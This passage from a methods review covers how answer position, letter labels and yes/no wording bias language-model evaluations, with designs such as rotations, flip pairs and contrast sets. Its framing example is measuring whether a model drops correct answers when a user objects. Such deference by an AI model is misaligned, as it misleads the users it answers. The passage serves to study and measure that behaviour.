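Frequent changes don't bias the average, but they make it less precise. If a model answers each of n items once per condition, and gets b items right only in the first condition and c right only in the second, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is roughly √(b + c)/n when b and c are similar. This error is 0.2 points for GPT-5 and 1.7 points for the small DeepSeek model, which would need about 60 times as many questions for the same precision. Ku also tested whether the two accuracies were within 2 points of each other. GPT-5,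 Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed every test, while the two small models passed none because their results were too noisy to rule out a larger difference.

GPT-5's scores are so high that shuffling could hardly have changed them. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer chat models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 1,700 difficult questions with the options in eight different orders. The models scored between about 56% and 72%, which left more room for shuffling to change the scores, but no model's accuracy varied by more than 2.6 points across the orders. When Song and colleagues reversed the options, GPT-6.1-sol lost 56 right answers and gained 62. GLM-5.3-Flash changed its choice on 620 questions, for a net gain of only 26 right answers. Most of these changes probably have little to do with order, since the closed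 models changed their answers nearly as often when asked again in the same order.

These results support random placement as a way to measure average accuracy. They are weak evidence of how strongly the models prefer particular positions, because a random key keeps the average stable even for a model that always chooses A.

### How strong the preferences are

To measure a model's preference for a letter, a researcher has to place the right answers deliberately instead of at random. Li and colleagues did this in the MMLU study described earlier. The table gives the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst letters for the right answer. It covers models that didn't use an extended reasoning mode.

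| Model | Answers at once | Told to think step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less position bias. The smallest model has the widest gap, but the trend among the others is weak when models answer immediately. Qwen3-235B has a wider gap than Qwen3-8B, a model about one-thirtieth its size. Telling the model to think step by step makes a more consistent difference than size does, although it didn't help GPT-5.2.

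The gap also depends on the language of the questions. On Chinese questions, again with step-by-step prompting, it was 20.8 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.2 for DeepSeek-V4. Because the gap is the highest score minus the lowest, noise alone produces some gap. With about 1,400 Chinese questions per letter, noise should account for roughly two points, far too little to explain GPT-5.2's result. Li and colleagues also describe models with an extended reasoning mode as nearly immune to position bias, but they tested that mode on only two DeepSeek models.

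Under a random key, a score would be close to the average over the four letters, so none of these gaps would appear in it. The gaps indicate how large an error a study could make if its right answers were at A in one condition and at D in the other.

Tests of the answer distribution can find weaker preferences. The usual statistic, chi-squared, compares the number of answers at each place with the number expected without a preference. It grows with the number of answers, so researchers often add Cramér's V, which rescales it to between 0 and 1. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) asked models to choose between responses to nuclear crises, with a new random order in every run. Over 29,580 decisions about escalation, Claude chose the first of five places 22.1% of the time and the second 18.8%, where 20% would be even. Chi-squared is about 96, which practically rules out chance, but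 Cramér's V is only about 0.03, which indicates a weak preference.

### Why high accuracy hides a preference

*Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects* (Tamba, 2026) applied these statistics to questions with known answers. GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 answered questions from five MMLU subjects in all 24 orders of the four options, which took 24,000 calls. Tamba publicly committed to predictions before seeing half of the data.

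A preference was detectable only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Within that band, the effect declined steadily from A to D in weaker models, while in a narrow range of ability, only D differed from the other positions. Tamba notes that the strongest models all score above the band on standard MMLU, where a preference can't be measured even if it exists.

Two hypothetical models both choose A whenever they have to guess, but one knows 80% of the answers and the other knows 98%. They give 1,200 answers, with the right answer placed equally often at each of four letters.

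| | Knows 80% | Knows 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 98.5% |
| Share of answers that are A | 40% | 26.5% |
| Chi-squared | 144 | 1.4 |
| Cramér's V | 0.20 | 0.02 |

If the answers are independent, chi-squared has to exceed 7.8 to be significant at the 5% level. The second model's value is far below that, although its habit when guessing is just as extreme as the first model's. Answers to the same question with the options in different orders aren't independent, so a test that accounted for this would have even less power.

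The upper end of Tamba's band follows from this arithmetic, and its exact value depends on the number of questions. The lower end is less convincing as a general rule. GPT-2 showed an obvious preference for A in the test described earlier, where it scored 23.1% on MMLU. Four models and five subjects are probably too few to locate a lower limit.

Forcing the model to guess reveals a hidden preference more directly. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) removed the question from 400 legal multiple-choice items, left only the options, and put the right answer at each of the four places in turn. The spread across the places was 52.8 points for Sonnet 4.6 but only 8.5 for GPT-5.6, so two recent commercial models can differ greatly in how they guess. On these items, the preference was mainly for the place and only secondarily for the letter, the opposite of what Zheng and colleagues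 found.

Even Sonnet 4.6's large preference hardly affected its average accuracy. Without the question, it scored 34.3% in the original order and 35.7% averaged over the four placements.

That result helps interpret a study that seems to show position hardly matters. In *Does Question Really Matter?* (AAAI 2026), Cao, Pan and colleagues asked why models often choose the right answer without seeing the question. They tested 17 open models from 2023 and 2024 on six benchmarks. When the models saw only the options, shuffling them changed the average score on ARC Challenge from 38.37% to 38.19%, and the changes on the other benchmarks weren't significant either. Contamination, where a model has seen test items in training, had a much larger effect. After Cao and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 15 MMLU subjects, its score without the question rose from 30.8% to 63.1% on those subjects, but only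 from 27.7% to 36.5% on 15 others.

This is good evidence that position doesn't explain why models beat chance without seeing the question. It doesn't show that the models lack a position preference, because a strong preference would also leave the average unchanged if the right answers were already spread over the letters, as with Sonnet 4.6.

Contamination is also less of a threat to a comparison between conditions than to a benchmark score. A memorised answer makes an item easier in both conditions, so pairing removes its main effect. An interaction remains if the model changes memorised answers less often than others when a user objects.

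### When random placement suffices

Random placement is enough for average accuracy on the same items if two requirements are met. One is that the model's position preference stays the same in every test condition. If the preference changes, accuracy can fall even with a balanced key, as shown earlier for a model with partial knowledge. Ordinary prompt changes can alter the preference, as the instruction to think step by step did for DeepSeek-V4. A confident user can also alter it, as in the study by Huang and Zhang.

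A researcher who has placed the options at random can use the same data to partly check whether position preference affects answers differently in the two conditions, by comparing how often the model chooses each position. The check is weakest when the model is nearly always right in the neutral condition, because a preference would hardly show there. If the tested prompt makes the model less certain, it guesses more, and the preference then affects many answers.

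The researcher should also randomize the order of each item's answer options once and keep that order in both conditions. A new order for each condition would still give an unbiased average if the model's position preference is constant, but it would add flips unrelated to the tested prompt.

The other condition is that cues aren't tied to one answer position. Suppose a model answers every yes/no item correctly without an objection, but an objection makes it choose the first printed option on 10% of items, whatever the user suggested. If the user's wrong suggestion is always printed first, the model seems to follow the user on 10% of the items. If the suggestion's position is random, the rate is 10% when it comes first and zero when it comes second. A model that deferred to the user would follow the suggestion about equally often in both positions.

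The average over both places would still be 5%, because the objection also changed the model's preference. With four options, the researcher could detect this by counting how often the model moved to wrong options that the user hadn't mentioned. A yes/no item has only one wrong option, so the researcher has to compare the two places.

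## Showing every option in every position

Some researchers argue that each item should be its own control. The evaluator asks every item several times, with each option in each position, instead of spreading the right answers evenly over the test. If a model answers "no" whether "no" comes first or second, the option's position can't explain the answer. *Hearing the Order* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that answer questions about sound recordings, takes the strongest form of this view, arguing that only asking each question with its options in every possible order makes an evaluation reliable and fair.

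Asking each item in both orders solves the problem at the end of the previous section, where an objection made a model choose the first printed option on 10% of yes/no items. That model would switch to the user's answer in only one order, while a model that deferred to the user would switch in both.

### From one swap to all permutations

The simplest design is a two-way swap. The evaluator asks about the Sharks once with the options printed as "Yes, No" and once as "No, Yes", which covers every possible order of two options. With a neutral condition and an objection condition, the swap doubles the number of calls for BoolQ's 3,270 validation items from 6,540 to 13,080.

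With more options, the evaluator has to choose between designs. Call four options 1, 2, 3 and 4. A forward-and-reverse pair uses the orders 1234 and 4321. A cyclic rotation uses 1234, 4123, 3412 and 2341. The number of calls per item and condition is:

| Design | 2 options | 4 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward and reverse | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cyclic rotation | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| All permutations | 2 | 24 | 3,628,800 |

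The forward-and-reverse pair needs only two runs per question, but with four options it shows each one in only two positions. Options 1 and 4 appear only at A and D, and options 2 and 3 only at B and C. Suppose a model's position preference adds 3, 1, −1 and −3 to the log scores of the options at A, B, C and D. Over the two orders, every option receives a total of 0, so the preference cancels. If the model instead favours A alone, with 3, −1, −1 and −1, options 1 and 4 each receive a total of 2, and options 2 and 3 each receive −2. Part of the preference remains as an advantage for the outer options.

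Rotating the options shows each one once in every position, so any fixed preference for a position adds the same total to each option's score. But rotation keeps the options in the same circular order. With four options, option 2 comes directly after option 1 in three of the four orders, and option 3 never does. If option 2 looks better right after option 1, rotating won't reveal it. A rotation covers only one circular order, out of six for four options and 362,880 for ten.

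Zhang (2026), in *IJev*, tested how much option order still affects answers after rotation in five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. One method averaged the model's probabilities over all rotations of a starting order and corrected for letter preferences. With this method, shuffling the starting order still changed the chosen option on 1.4% to 39.4% of items, depending on the model and benchmark. With a single listing and no rotation, the range was 7.9% to 59.7%. These models are small, so the percentages may not apply to stronger ones.

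Asking in all permutations removes the influence of neighbours too, but it is impractical for ten options.

### Letters still move with places

In all these designs the first option is still labelled A, so a researcher can't tell a preference for a letter from a preference for its position. This doesn't matter if the researcher only wants to balance out both preferences, but to find out which one a model has, they must reassign the letters to different positions.

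In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) separated the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its place by printing the letters in a scrambled order, such as B, D, A, C. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation of accuracy across the right answer's letters was 5.5 points with the usual order, 5.1 with scrambled letters and 1.0 with no letters. They concluded that letters mattered more than places, although some other models still had a marked preference for certain places after the letters were removed. The unnatural layout also made the test somewhat harder, lowering GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 67.2% to 63.9%.

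Combining every rotation of the options with every rotation of the letters shows each option in every combination of letter and position. This takes K² calls for an item with K options, or 4 calls for a yes/no item, 16 for four options and 100 for ten. The calls for a yes/no item use the four layouts tabulated in the first section. These layouts do not balance out a preference for the word "yes"; doing that requires rewording the question.

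### One bias score for two kinds of behaviour

Researchers often summarise a model's preference for certain letters with a score for how unevenly its answers are spread across them. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) proves that this score is the product of two quantities. The proof requires a balanced set of orderings, in which every option of every item appears equally often at each letter.

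Let F be the flip rate, here the share of items on which the model's chosen option changes at least once across the orderings. When an item doesn't flip, the model chooses the same option every time. That option appears equally often at each of the K letters, so each letter gets 1/K of the item's answers, whether the option is right or wrong.

Only flipping items can make the overall distribution uneven. Let g(r) be the share of their answers that fall on letter r, and f(r) the share of all answers on that letter. Then

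f(r) = (1 − F) × 1/K + F × g(r).

Subtracting 1/K from both sides gives

f(r) − 1/K = F × [g(r) − 1/K].

This holds for every letter, so the standard deviations across letters have the same relation:

SD(f) = F × SD(g).

Ok and colleagues call SD(g) the positional skew, which describes how strongly the changing answers lean towards certain letters. Both factors can be calculated without the answer key.

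Two hypothetical models show how much the single score can hide:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 20% | 60% |
| Flipping items' answers on A / B / C / D | 55 / 25 / 10 / 10% | 35 / 25 / 20 / 20% |
| Positional skew | 0.184 | 0.061 |
| All answers on A / B / C / D | 31 / 25 / 22 / 22% | 31 / 25 / 22 / 22% |
| Flip rate × skew | 0.037 | 0.037 |

The two models have the same overall distribution of letters, but model X has a strong preference that affects few items, while model Y has a weak one and changes its answer on most items. A study that counts changed answers as deference would have a far more serious problem with Y.

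The flip rate also limits how much accuracy can change between any two orderings. An item that doesn't flip is right in every ordering or wrong in every ordering, so X's accuracy can change by at most 20 points and Y's by at most 60. With four options, each flipping item is answered wrong in at least one of its four orderings, so Y's average accuracy can't exceed 85%.

If a model's answer to an item flips when its two options are swapped, the model has chosen the same letter both times, either A or B. Suppose a model flips on 10% of BoolQ items and chooses A both times on 80% of those. The skew is then 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the flip rate times the skew is 0.03, so 53% of all its answers are A. If the flips were only noise, about half would get A twice and half B twice, and the skew would be close to zero.

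The identity does not hold for an unbalanced set of orderings, because items that don't flip can then contribute to the unevenness. When Ok and colleagues used four random orders per item, the score typically differed from the product by about a sixth. They also derive a correction that removes the error without the answer key.

### What the two factors measure

The identity is arithmetic and doesn't explain why a model flips. To investigate why, Ok and colleagues tested 41 open model versions with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on 12 benchmarks, which had two, four or ten options. They asked every item in every rotation and read the answer from the next-letter probabilities. *Bits or permutations?*, described in the previous section, summarises this comparison.

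The flip rate fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. The correlation between skew and accuracy was only −0.33. Part of the flip rate's correlation is unavoidable, because an accurate model can't change its answers often. But this limit doesn't apply with four options and an accuracy of 75% or less, and the correlation there was still −0.88.

Flips were most common when the model's two leading options were nearly equally probable. In a pair of one flipping and one stable item, the flipping item had the smaller gap between those two probabilities in the original order about 85% of the time. The figure was still 76% among items that a model got wrong in every rotation. This supports Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's conjecture, but it doesn't prove that uncertainty causes the flips.

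The skew, in contrast, followed the model's general preference for certain letters. When Ok and colleagues divided the probabilities by an estimate of that preference, the skew typically fell by about a third. When they used the same numbers but assigned them to the wrong letters, it rose by about a third. The flip rate hardly changed in either case.

### Correction and aggregation change different things

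Prior correction divides out a model's letter preference in each ordering separately. Aggregation combines the answers from several orderings. Ok and colleagues tested a form of aggregation that multiplies each option's probability in one order by its probability in the reverse order, then picks the option with the largest product. They compared the two methods on benchmarks with at least three options. The typical changes in the table are geometric means over combinations of model and benchmark.

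| | Neither | Prior correction | Aggregation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical change in flip rate | – | 0% | −42% | −42% |
| Typical change in skew | – | −32% | −24% | −37% |
| Gap between best and worst letter for the right answer, in points | 16.7 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| Pairs of models whose ranking depends on the rotation | 15.4% | 15.4% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Change in accuracy, in points | – | +0.5 | +2.8 | +2.9 |
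| Change in share of items with the same wrong answer in every rotation, in points | – | +0.3 | +6.2 | +6.6 |

Prior correction and aggregation perform about equally well on the gap between letters, but only aggregation makes answers more stable. With prior correction, as many answers change with the option order as before, and model rankings remain just as unstable. With aggregation, about two in five items whose answers stopped changing settled on a wrong option. In nine out of ten of these cases, the model had already chosen that option most often, so aggregation mostly made an existing tendency consistent.

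Aggregation changes which items can be used to measure deference. If a model is right about an item in only one of four orders, it may be wrong in all four after aggregation, so a user has no right answer to talk it out of. A lower flip rate is therefore not enough to show that the measurement has improved. Ok and colleagues recommend reporting the flip rate, the skew and accuracy together.

### Reordering compared with asking again

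Open models should give the same answer when a prompt is repeated, because the evaluator reads probabilities or always takes the most probable next word. Commercial models often answer differently when asked again, so their flip rate includes changes that option order didn't cause. Ok and colleagues checked this by giving three commercial models 535 MMLU questions in all four rotations, with the first order run twice. The table shows how often two calls disagreed.

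| Model | Same order again | Different order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6-luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

The difference was larger than chance would explain only for GPT-6-luna. Its flip rate over the four rotations was 34.2%, which would look like extreme sensitivity to order if nobody had repeated the first prompt. Song and colleagues found similar results for the closed models they tested.

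Jev, a commercial decision model, returns probabilities for the permitted answers without writing any text. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) reports that, on each of three datasets, reordering the options changed Jev's probabilities about four times as much as repeating the same request. The exact ratio is uncertain because each dataset had only 30 examples, but reordering had the larger effect in all three.

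A researcher therefore needs to repeat the neutral call with the options in the same order, as well as make the reordered calls. For a yes/no item in the neutral condition, that makes three calls: "Yes, No", "No, Yes" and "Yes, No" again.

### Reducing the cost

The usual objection to these designs is that they take too much computation. This objection is weakest for BoolQ, where a complete design only doubles the number of calls and the second call can take little computation. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025) store the model's computation for the question and passage and reuse it for each order of the options. This saved up to 54.4% of the tokens (words or word fragments) that the model had to process. If a BoolQ passage and question have 150 tokens and the options 10, running both orders takes 170 tokens instead of 320. The options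 have to come after the passage, because the stored part must be identical in both prompts.

For larger sets of options, researchers can use some of the orders. Goliakova, Renard and colleagues (2025), in *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks*, asked ten models with fewer than 10 billion parameters the questions of 17 tasks in all permutations, then checked how well smaller designs predicted the full flip rate. The figures are R², the share of the variation between models and tasks that each design accounts for:

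| Orders used | R² with the full flip rate |
|---|---|
| Cyclic rotation | 0.95 |
| Equally many random orders | 0.94 |
| Forward and reverse | 0.83 |
| Two random orders | 0.48 |

Rotation is therefore good enough to rank models by their flip rate, but it underestimates the rate itself. Among eight models that Ok and colleagues tested in all 24 orders of four options, the average flip rate was 37.7% with rotation and 47.2% with all orders. About one in ten items that were stable under rotation flipped in another balanced set of four orders.

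More orders give a model more chances to change its answer. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers*, tested three models on questions about videos and found that 25.3% of items flipped with two orders, 42.4% with four and 54.0% with ten. Two studies of the same model could therefore report very different flip rates because they used different numbers of orders. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) uses the share of pairs of orders that give different answers, which doesn't grow systematically with the number of orders. For these video questions, that share would be about 25% with two, four or ten orders. A comparison between a neutral and a tested condition should at least use the same orders in both.

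Another way to reduce the number of calls is to repeat only the uncertain items. Khan and L (2026), in *Maya a1*, tested a small decision model called Laya and found that 54% of answers flipped in the least confident third of items, but only 8% in the most confident third. The least confident third contained about 69% of all flips. In the video study, the fifth of items with the narrowest margin between the leading options contained only 31.6% of the flips, but it could have contained at most about 35%, because more than half of all items flipped.

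Selective repetition is riskier when the aim is to compare conditions. The model may answer an item confidently under the neutral prompt but become uncertain about it after an objection. A researcher who used the neutral answers to choose which items to repeat would leave that item out.

With many options, the evaluator could instead rotate only the likely ones. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) finds that order mostly affects which of its few highest-ranked options a model chooses. Its method scores each option separately, then rotates the best candidates. Zhang says this takes less computation but tends to lose accuracy.

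### What an average over orderings estimates

Average accuracy over balanced orderings estimates how often a model would be right if the options came in a random order, not how often it would be right without a position preference.

In the earlier example, with log-odds of 1 and a preference of 2 for the first place, the log-odds are 3 when the right answer comes first and −1 when it comes second. The model is right 95.3% of the time in the first case and 26.9% in the second, an average of 61.1%. Without the preference, it would be right 73.1% of the time.

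Averaging the log-odds instead gives (3 − 1)/2 = 1, the value without the preference. The same method isolates the target effect even if the tested prompt changes the preference. In the notation used earlier, with a place preference β₁ and a target effect τ in the tested condition, the two orders give

θ − bᵢ + β₁ + τ and θ − bᵢ − β₁ + τ,

so their average is θ − bᵢ + τ. Subtracting the same average for the neutral condition leaves τ. This is the best argument for making each item its own control, since random placement can't remove a changing preference from each item. It requires access to the probabilities, and it assumes that the preference simply adds to the log-odds.

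If the evaluator records only the most probable answer, the model in the example is right in one order and wrong in the other, so its average accuracy on this item is 50%. Averaging the log-odds gives the right answer, which would score 100%, while requiring a right answer in every order would give a score of zero. Goliakova and colleagues point out that an average of 50% over a whole test is also ambiguous, because the model may be right in every order on half the items or in half the orders on every item. They propose reporting the share of items answered correctly in every order, which *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* calls worst-case accuracy. This share can only fall or stay the same as the evaluator adds orders, so evaluators need to report the number of orders used.

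A majority vote over orderings measures accuracy when the model answers each question once per ordering and the answers are combined, whereas most users ask only once. On one set of questions about sound, Lin and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 74.0% in the original order, 76.0% with a vote over rotations and 78.0% with a vote over all 24 orders. They regard the last figure as the most reliable estimate of the model's true capability, but the higher score doesn't establish that, because voting can correct occasional errors whether or not position caused them. Voting can also make little difference. Khan and L report that Laya had an average accuracy of 69.1% and scored 69.7% with a confidence-weighted vote.

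Voting over several option orders can raise accuracy, but it does not always produce a consistent answer. *Order Matters*, Megagon Labs' summary of Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's work, reports that two methods, including a majority vote over ten random orders, raised accuracy by up to 8 points, but concludes that better methods are still needed. In the video study, a vote over ten orders raised accuracy by about 2 points. When Zhu and colleagues compared votes over two separate sets of four orders, the winning answers differed on 18.2% of items.

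## Separating position, wording and verdict in yes/no questions

Swapping the printed order of the answers can show that a "no" to the Sharks question isn't due to position. The model may still have answered "no" because it understood the passage, because it prefers that word, or because it tends to reject whatever a question proposes. The swap can't separate these explanations, because in either order the word "no" expresses the same verdict, that the Sharks have not won.

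To separate them, the researcher has to reword the question so that a consistent model changes its answer. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) does this with moral dilemmas, asking "Do you approve?" in one prompt and "Do you oppose?" in another.

### The crossed design

Each of Huang's dilemmas has two possible courses of action. One breaks a moral rule for a greater benefit, and the other keeps to the rule. The two questions about the first course differ only in the word "approve" or "oppose", so support for it means answering "yes" to one and "no" to the other. Huang calls two such prompts a flip pair. (The flip is in the wording, not in the model's answer.)

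Let p(+) be the probability that the model supports the course when "yes" expresses support, and p(−) the probability when "no" does. Then

z = p(+) + p(−) − 1

b = p(+) − p(−).

The symmetric part, z, measures the model's stance, since a preference for either word raises one probability and lowers the other. The antisymmetric part, b, measures the model's preference for "yes" or "no". A model that always supports the course has z = 1 and b = 0, while one that always answers "no" has z = 0 and b = −1. Equivalently, b is twice the share of "yes" answers across the pair, minus 1, so it is zero for a consistent model, which answers "yes" to exactly one of the two questions.

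An ordinary test of this kind prints "yes" first in both prompts, so its b mixes the pull of the word with the pull of the place. Huang asks both questions in both orders and splits the ordinary contrast exactly:

position term = ½ [b(yes first) − b(no first)]

word term = ½ [b(yes first) + b(no first)].

The two terms add up to b(yes first). The table gives the answers of four hypothetical models, each with a single fixed tendency.

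| Tendency | Approve? (yes first) | Oppose? (yes first) | Approve? (no first) | Oppose? (no first) | Position term | Word term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the course | Yes | No | Yes | No | 0 | 0 |
| Picks the last option | No | No | Yes | Yes | −1 | 0 |
| Prefers the word "no" | No | No | No | No | 0 | −1 |
| Rejects any proposal | No | No | No | No | 0 | −1 |

The last two rows are identical, so the word term doesn't separate a preference for a word from a preference for a verdict. To separate them, Huang replaces the answer words with neutral labels, telling the model, for example, to answer "A" for yes or "B" for no. Eight prompts cover every combination of whether the question asks about approving or opposing, which letter means yes, and which option comes first.

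Each answer scores +1 if its letter means yes and −1 if it means no. The average over the eight prompts is what Huang calls verdict attachment, a preference for the affirmative verdict. A consistent stance averages to zero because half the prompts ask about approving and half about opposing. A fixed preference for a letter or a position also averages to zero. The researcher can measure these other effects from the same eight answers by reversing the sign of half of them before averaging. Reversing the "oppose" prompts gives the stance, reversing those where A means no gives the letter preference, and reversing those where the "no" option comes first gives the position preference.

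### Two models with opposite results

Huang ran 1.35 million trials on 20 dilemmas with ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in 23 configurations that differ mainly in how much the model reasons before answering. The main analysis covers 18 dilemmas, because some models refused to answer the other two. The results are less certain than the number of trials suggests, because the uncertainty about other dilemmas depends on those 18. In Huang's simulation, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only about 90% of the time.

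The table compares two models with reasoning switched off. The percentages are calculated from the terms above them, and a consistent model would have 50% in both rows.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contrast (yes first) | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| Position term | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Word term | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| "Yes" answers, both orders | 15% | 49% |
| Verdict attachment (letters A and B) | +0.04 | +0.42 |
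| Affirmative answers with letters | 52% | 71% |

Sonnet 4.5 answered "yes" about 5% of the time when "yes" came first and about 26% when it came last. It therefore favoured both the word "no" and the last place, and in the ordinary layout, where "no" comes last, both preferences lead it to answer "no". When the answers were letters, its preference for rejecting disappeared, but it favoured B over A by 0.40 on the same scale.

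These figures for Sonnet 4.5 are less secure than the size of the effect suggests, because they rest on 42.6% of the planned sets of matching prompts. Huang could read an answer in about 97% of replies when "yes" came first, but only about 65% when "no" came first. The strong lean towards "no" is hard to doubt, but the estimates of how much comes from the word and how much from its position rely on the "no"-first prompts, where many answers are missing.

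GPT-5.6-Luna would pass a test that balanced the wording and the printed order. Its ordinary contrast isn't distinguishable from zero, but with letters as labels it gave the affirmative answer 71% of the time. The interval for its verdict attachment runs from +0.27 to +0.58. Huang repeated the test at three levels of reasoning with other labels, including numerals, plus and minus signs, and Chinese words, and found a positive attachment in all fifteen combinations of label and reasoning level.

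Huang interprets this as a preference for affirming, which the yes/no format hides. For that to be right, a preference for the word "no" of about the same size would have to cancel it in the yes/no format. Luna may instead affirm more when it has to translate its answer into a label. The experiment can't rule this out, because the prompts that remove the words "yes" and "no" also add the translation step. In either case, switching from words to letters to avoid a word preference can introduce a new preference.

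The result also depends on how the question is reversed. In another experiment, Huang replaced the whole question with one about the opposite course of action, instead of changing "approve" to "oppose". Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, with an interval that includes zero, and its word term went from −0.03 to −0.29. Sonnet 4.5's word term went from −0.70 to −0.85. Repeating identical prompts weeks apart changed the results far less, so the new wording probably caused these shifts. The +0.42 therefore describes Luna only when the question is reversed by swapping "approve" and "oppose".

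Reasoning reduced Sonnet 4.5's ordinary contrast from −0.91 to −0.22. Luna's contrast hardly changed as reasoning effort increased, but its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.22, an improvement that the contrast alone doesn't show.

### Small contrasts on easy decisions

A preference has little effect when the model strongly favours one course. To measure how strongly, Huang had the models rate how acceptable each course was on numerical scales, which gives a stance θ between −1 and 1 without any yes/no answer. The probabilities in a flip pair then follow

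p(±) = σ((θ ± m)/s),

where σ is the logistic function, which converts log-odds to probabilities. The shift m measures how far the wording moves the model, and s measures how gradually its answer changes with its stance. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the fitted word effect has m = −0.42 and s = 0.375. These values imply b ≈ −0.51 for a dilemma with θ = 0, but only about −0.23 for one with θ = 0.8.

This is another ceiling effect, so similar small contrasts can mean different things. GPT-5.4-mini had a contrast of 0.01 with 17 of the 18 dilemmas near a tie, so a strong word preference would probably have shown. Gemini 3 Flash had a contrast of −0.03, but only three dilemmas were near a tie for it. According to the fitted model, it had both a word preference and a position preference that mostly did not show.

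Reading a model's probabilities instead of its answers doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, read next-word probabilities from a small open model and found almost no uncertainty in its answers for 17 of 18 question pairs. Changing which label stood for "yes" also altered several results.

### Decisions in free text

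Huang also removed the answer options. The model read the dilemma and said in its own words what it would do. A second model, the judge, recorded which course the first model had chosen, or that it hadn't clearly committed to either. Two judges from different model families agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored. All 159 disagreements were about whether the reply committed to a course, and the judges recorded the same choice in all 22,471 cases where both found a commitment.

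High agreement shows that the judges could read the decisions reliably, but two judges can also agree on a reply that the prompt has distorted. The comparison with the other methods is better evidence that the decisions were free of bias. Across the dilemmas, the stance from free text had a median correlation of 0.87 with the numerical ratings and 0.87 with the balanced yes/no answers. At least on these dilemmas, a researcher can therefore recover much the same stance with or without answer words, as long as the yes/no answers are balanced.

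### Reversing a BoolQ question

Huang's study used moral dilemmas, not factual questions, so we can't use its figures to estimate how strongly these models favour a word or verdict on BoolQ, where a passage usually settles the answer. But word preferences do occur on other tests. *RBCorr* (2026) reports a moderate lean towards "no" in every model it tested on yes/no datasets. Hasan and colleagues found strong leans on their logic questions, including in some current reasoning models, with the direction depending on the model.

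The design also works for BoolQ with one change. Because each item has a right answer, p(+) can be the accuracy on the version whose answer is "yes", and p(−) the accuracy on the version whose answer is "no". Then b is the gap between the two accuracies, and z is twice their average minus 1. Writing the second version is the hard part, and the table lists some candidates for the Sharks item.

| Question | Right answer | Comment |
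|---|---|---|
| Have the San Jose Sharks won a Stanley Cup? | No | The original |
| Haven't the San Jose Sharks won a Stanley Cup? | No | Negative in form, but the answer stays the same |
| Is it false that the San Jose Sharks have won a Stanley Cup? | Yes | Reverses the answer but adds a logical step |
| Are the San Jose Sharks still without a Stanley Cup? | Yes | Reads naturally, but someone has to write it for each item |
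| Have the San Jose Sharks reached a Stanley Cup final? | Yes | Asks about a different fact |

Braun warns against negative questions such as "Don't you agree…?", because it can be unclear whether "yes" means agreement with the statement or with its negation. On the English texts, all five models in that study answered "no" less often to "Don't you agree…?" than to "Do you agree…?", so the negative form changes the answers without reversing the question.

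Properly reversing every item balances the answer key. BoolQ's 3,270 validation items become 6,540 questions, and the answer is "yes" for exactly half of them, compared with 62% of the original items. Using both printed orders takes 13,080 calls per condition, and the eight-prompt version with letters takes 26,160.

The pairs also help to show why a user's objection changes a model's answers. If the objection makes the model defer, the model will give up right answers on both versions of an item. If the objection only makes the model say "no" more often, accuracy will fall where the right answer is "yes" and stay the same or rise where it is "no". The original Sharks item alone can't reveal a shift towards "no", because "no" is already the right answer.

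### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* that the people who make a dataset should also edit some of its test items slightly, so that the right answer usually changes. An original item and its edited versions form a contrast set. The researchers built contrast sets for BoolQ, including one based on a passage about Deion Sanders, who played both American football and baseball. The original question is whether Sanders ever won a World Series (no), and the edited question is whether he ever played in one (yes).

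For BoolQ, one annotator wrote 339 such questions in 70 sets and another checked them, which took about 16 hours in total. RoBERTa, a 2019 language model trained on BoolQ, scored 86.1% on the original test and 71.1% on the edited questions. It got every question right in 59.0% of the sets. Under this stricter score, a model that always answers "yes" would get no credit for any set containing both answers.

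Each set has almost five edited questions on average. If errors had been independent, RoBERTa would have got a far smaller share of sets entirely right, perhaps a fifth. The errors were therefore concentrated in some sets, so a researcher should treat the data as 70 observations rather than 339.

RoBERTa's score may have fallen 15 points because it relied on shortcuts that no longer worked after the edits, or because the edited questions were harder. Gardner and colleagues tested the second explanation on four other datasets, but not on BoolQ, by answering the original and edited questions themselves. Their scores fell by at most 6.8 points. In BoolQ, whether Sanders played in a World Series may well be easier to find in the passage than whether Sanders won one, and other edits could make a question harder.

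### When the reversed question is harder

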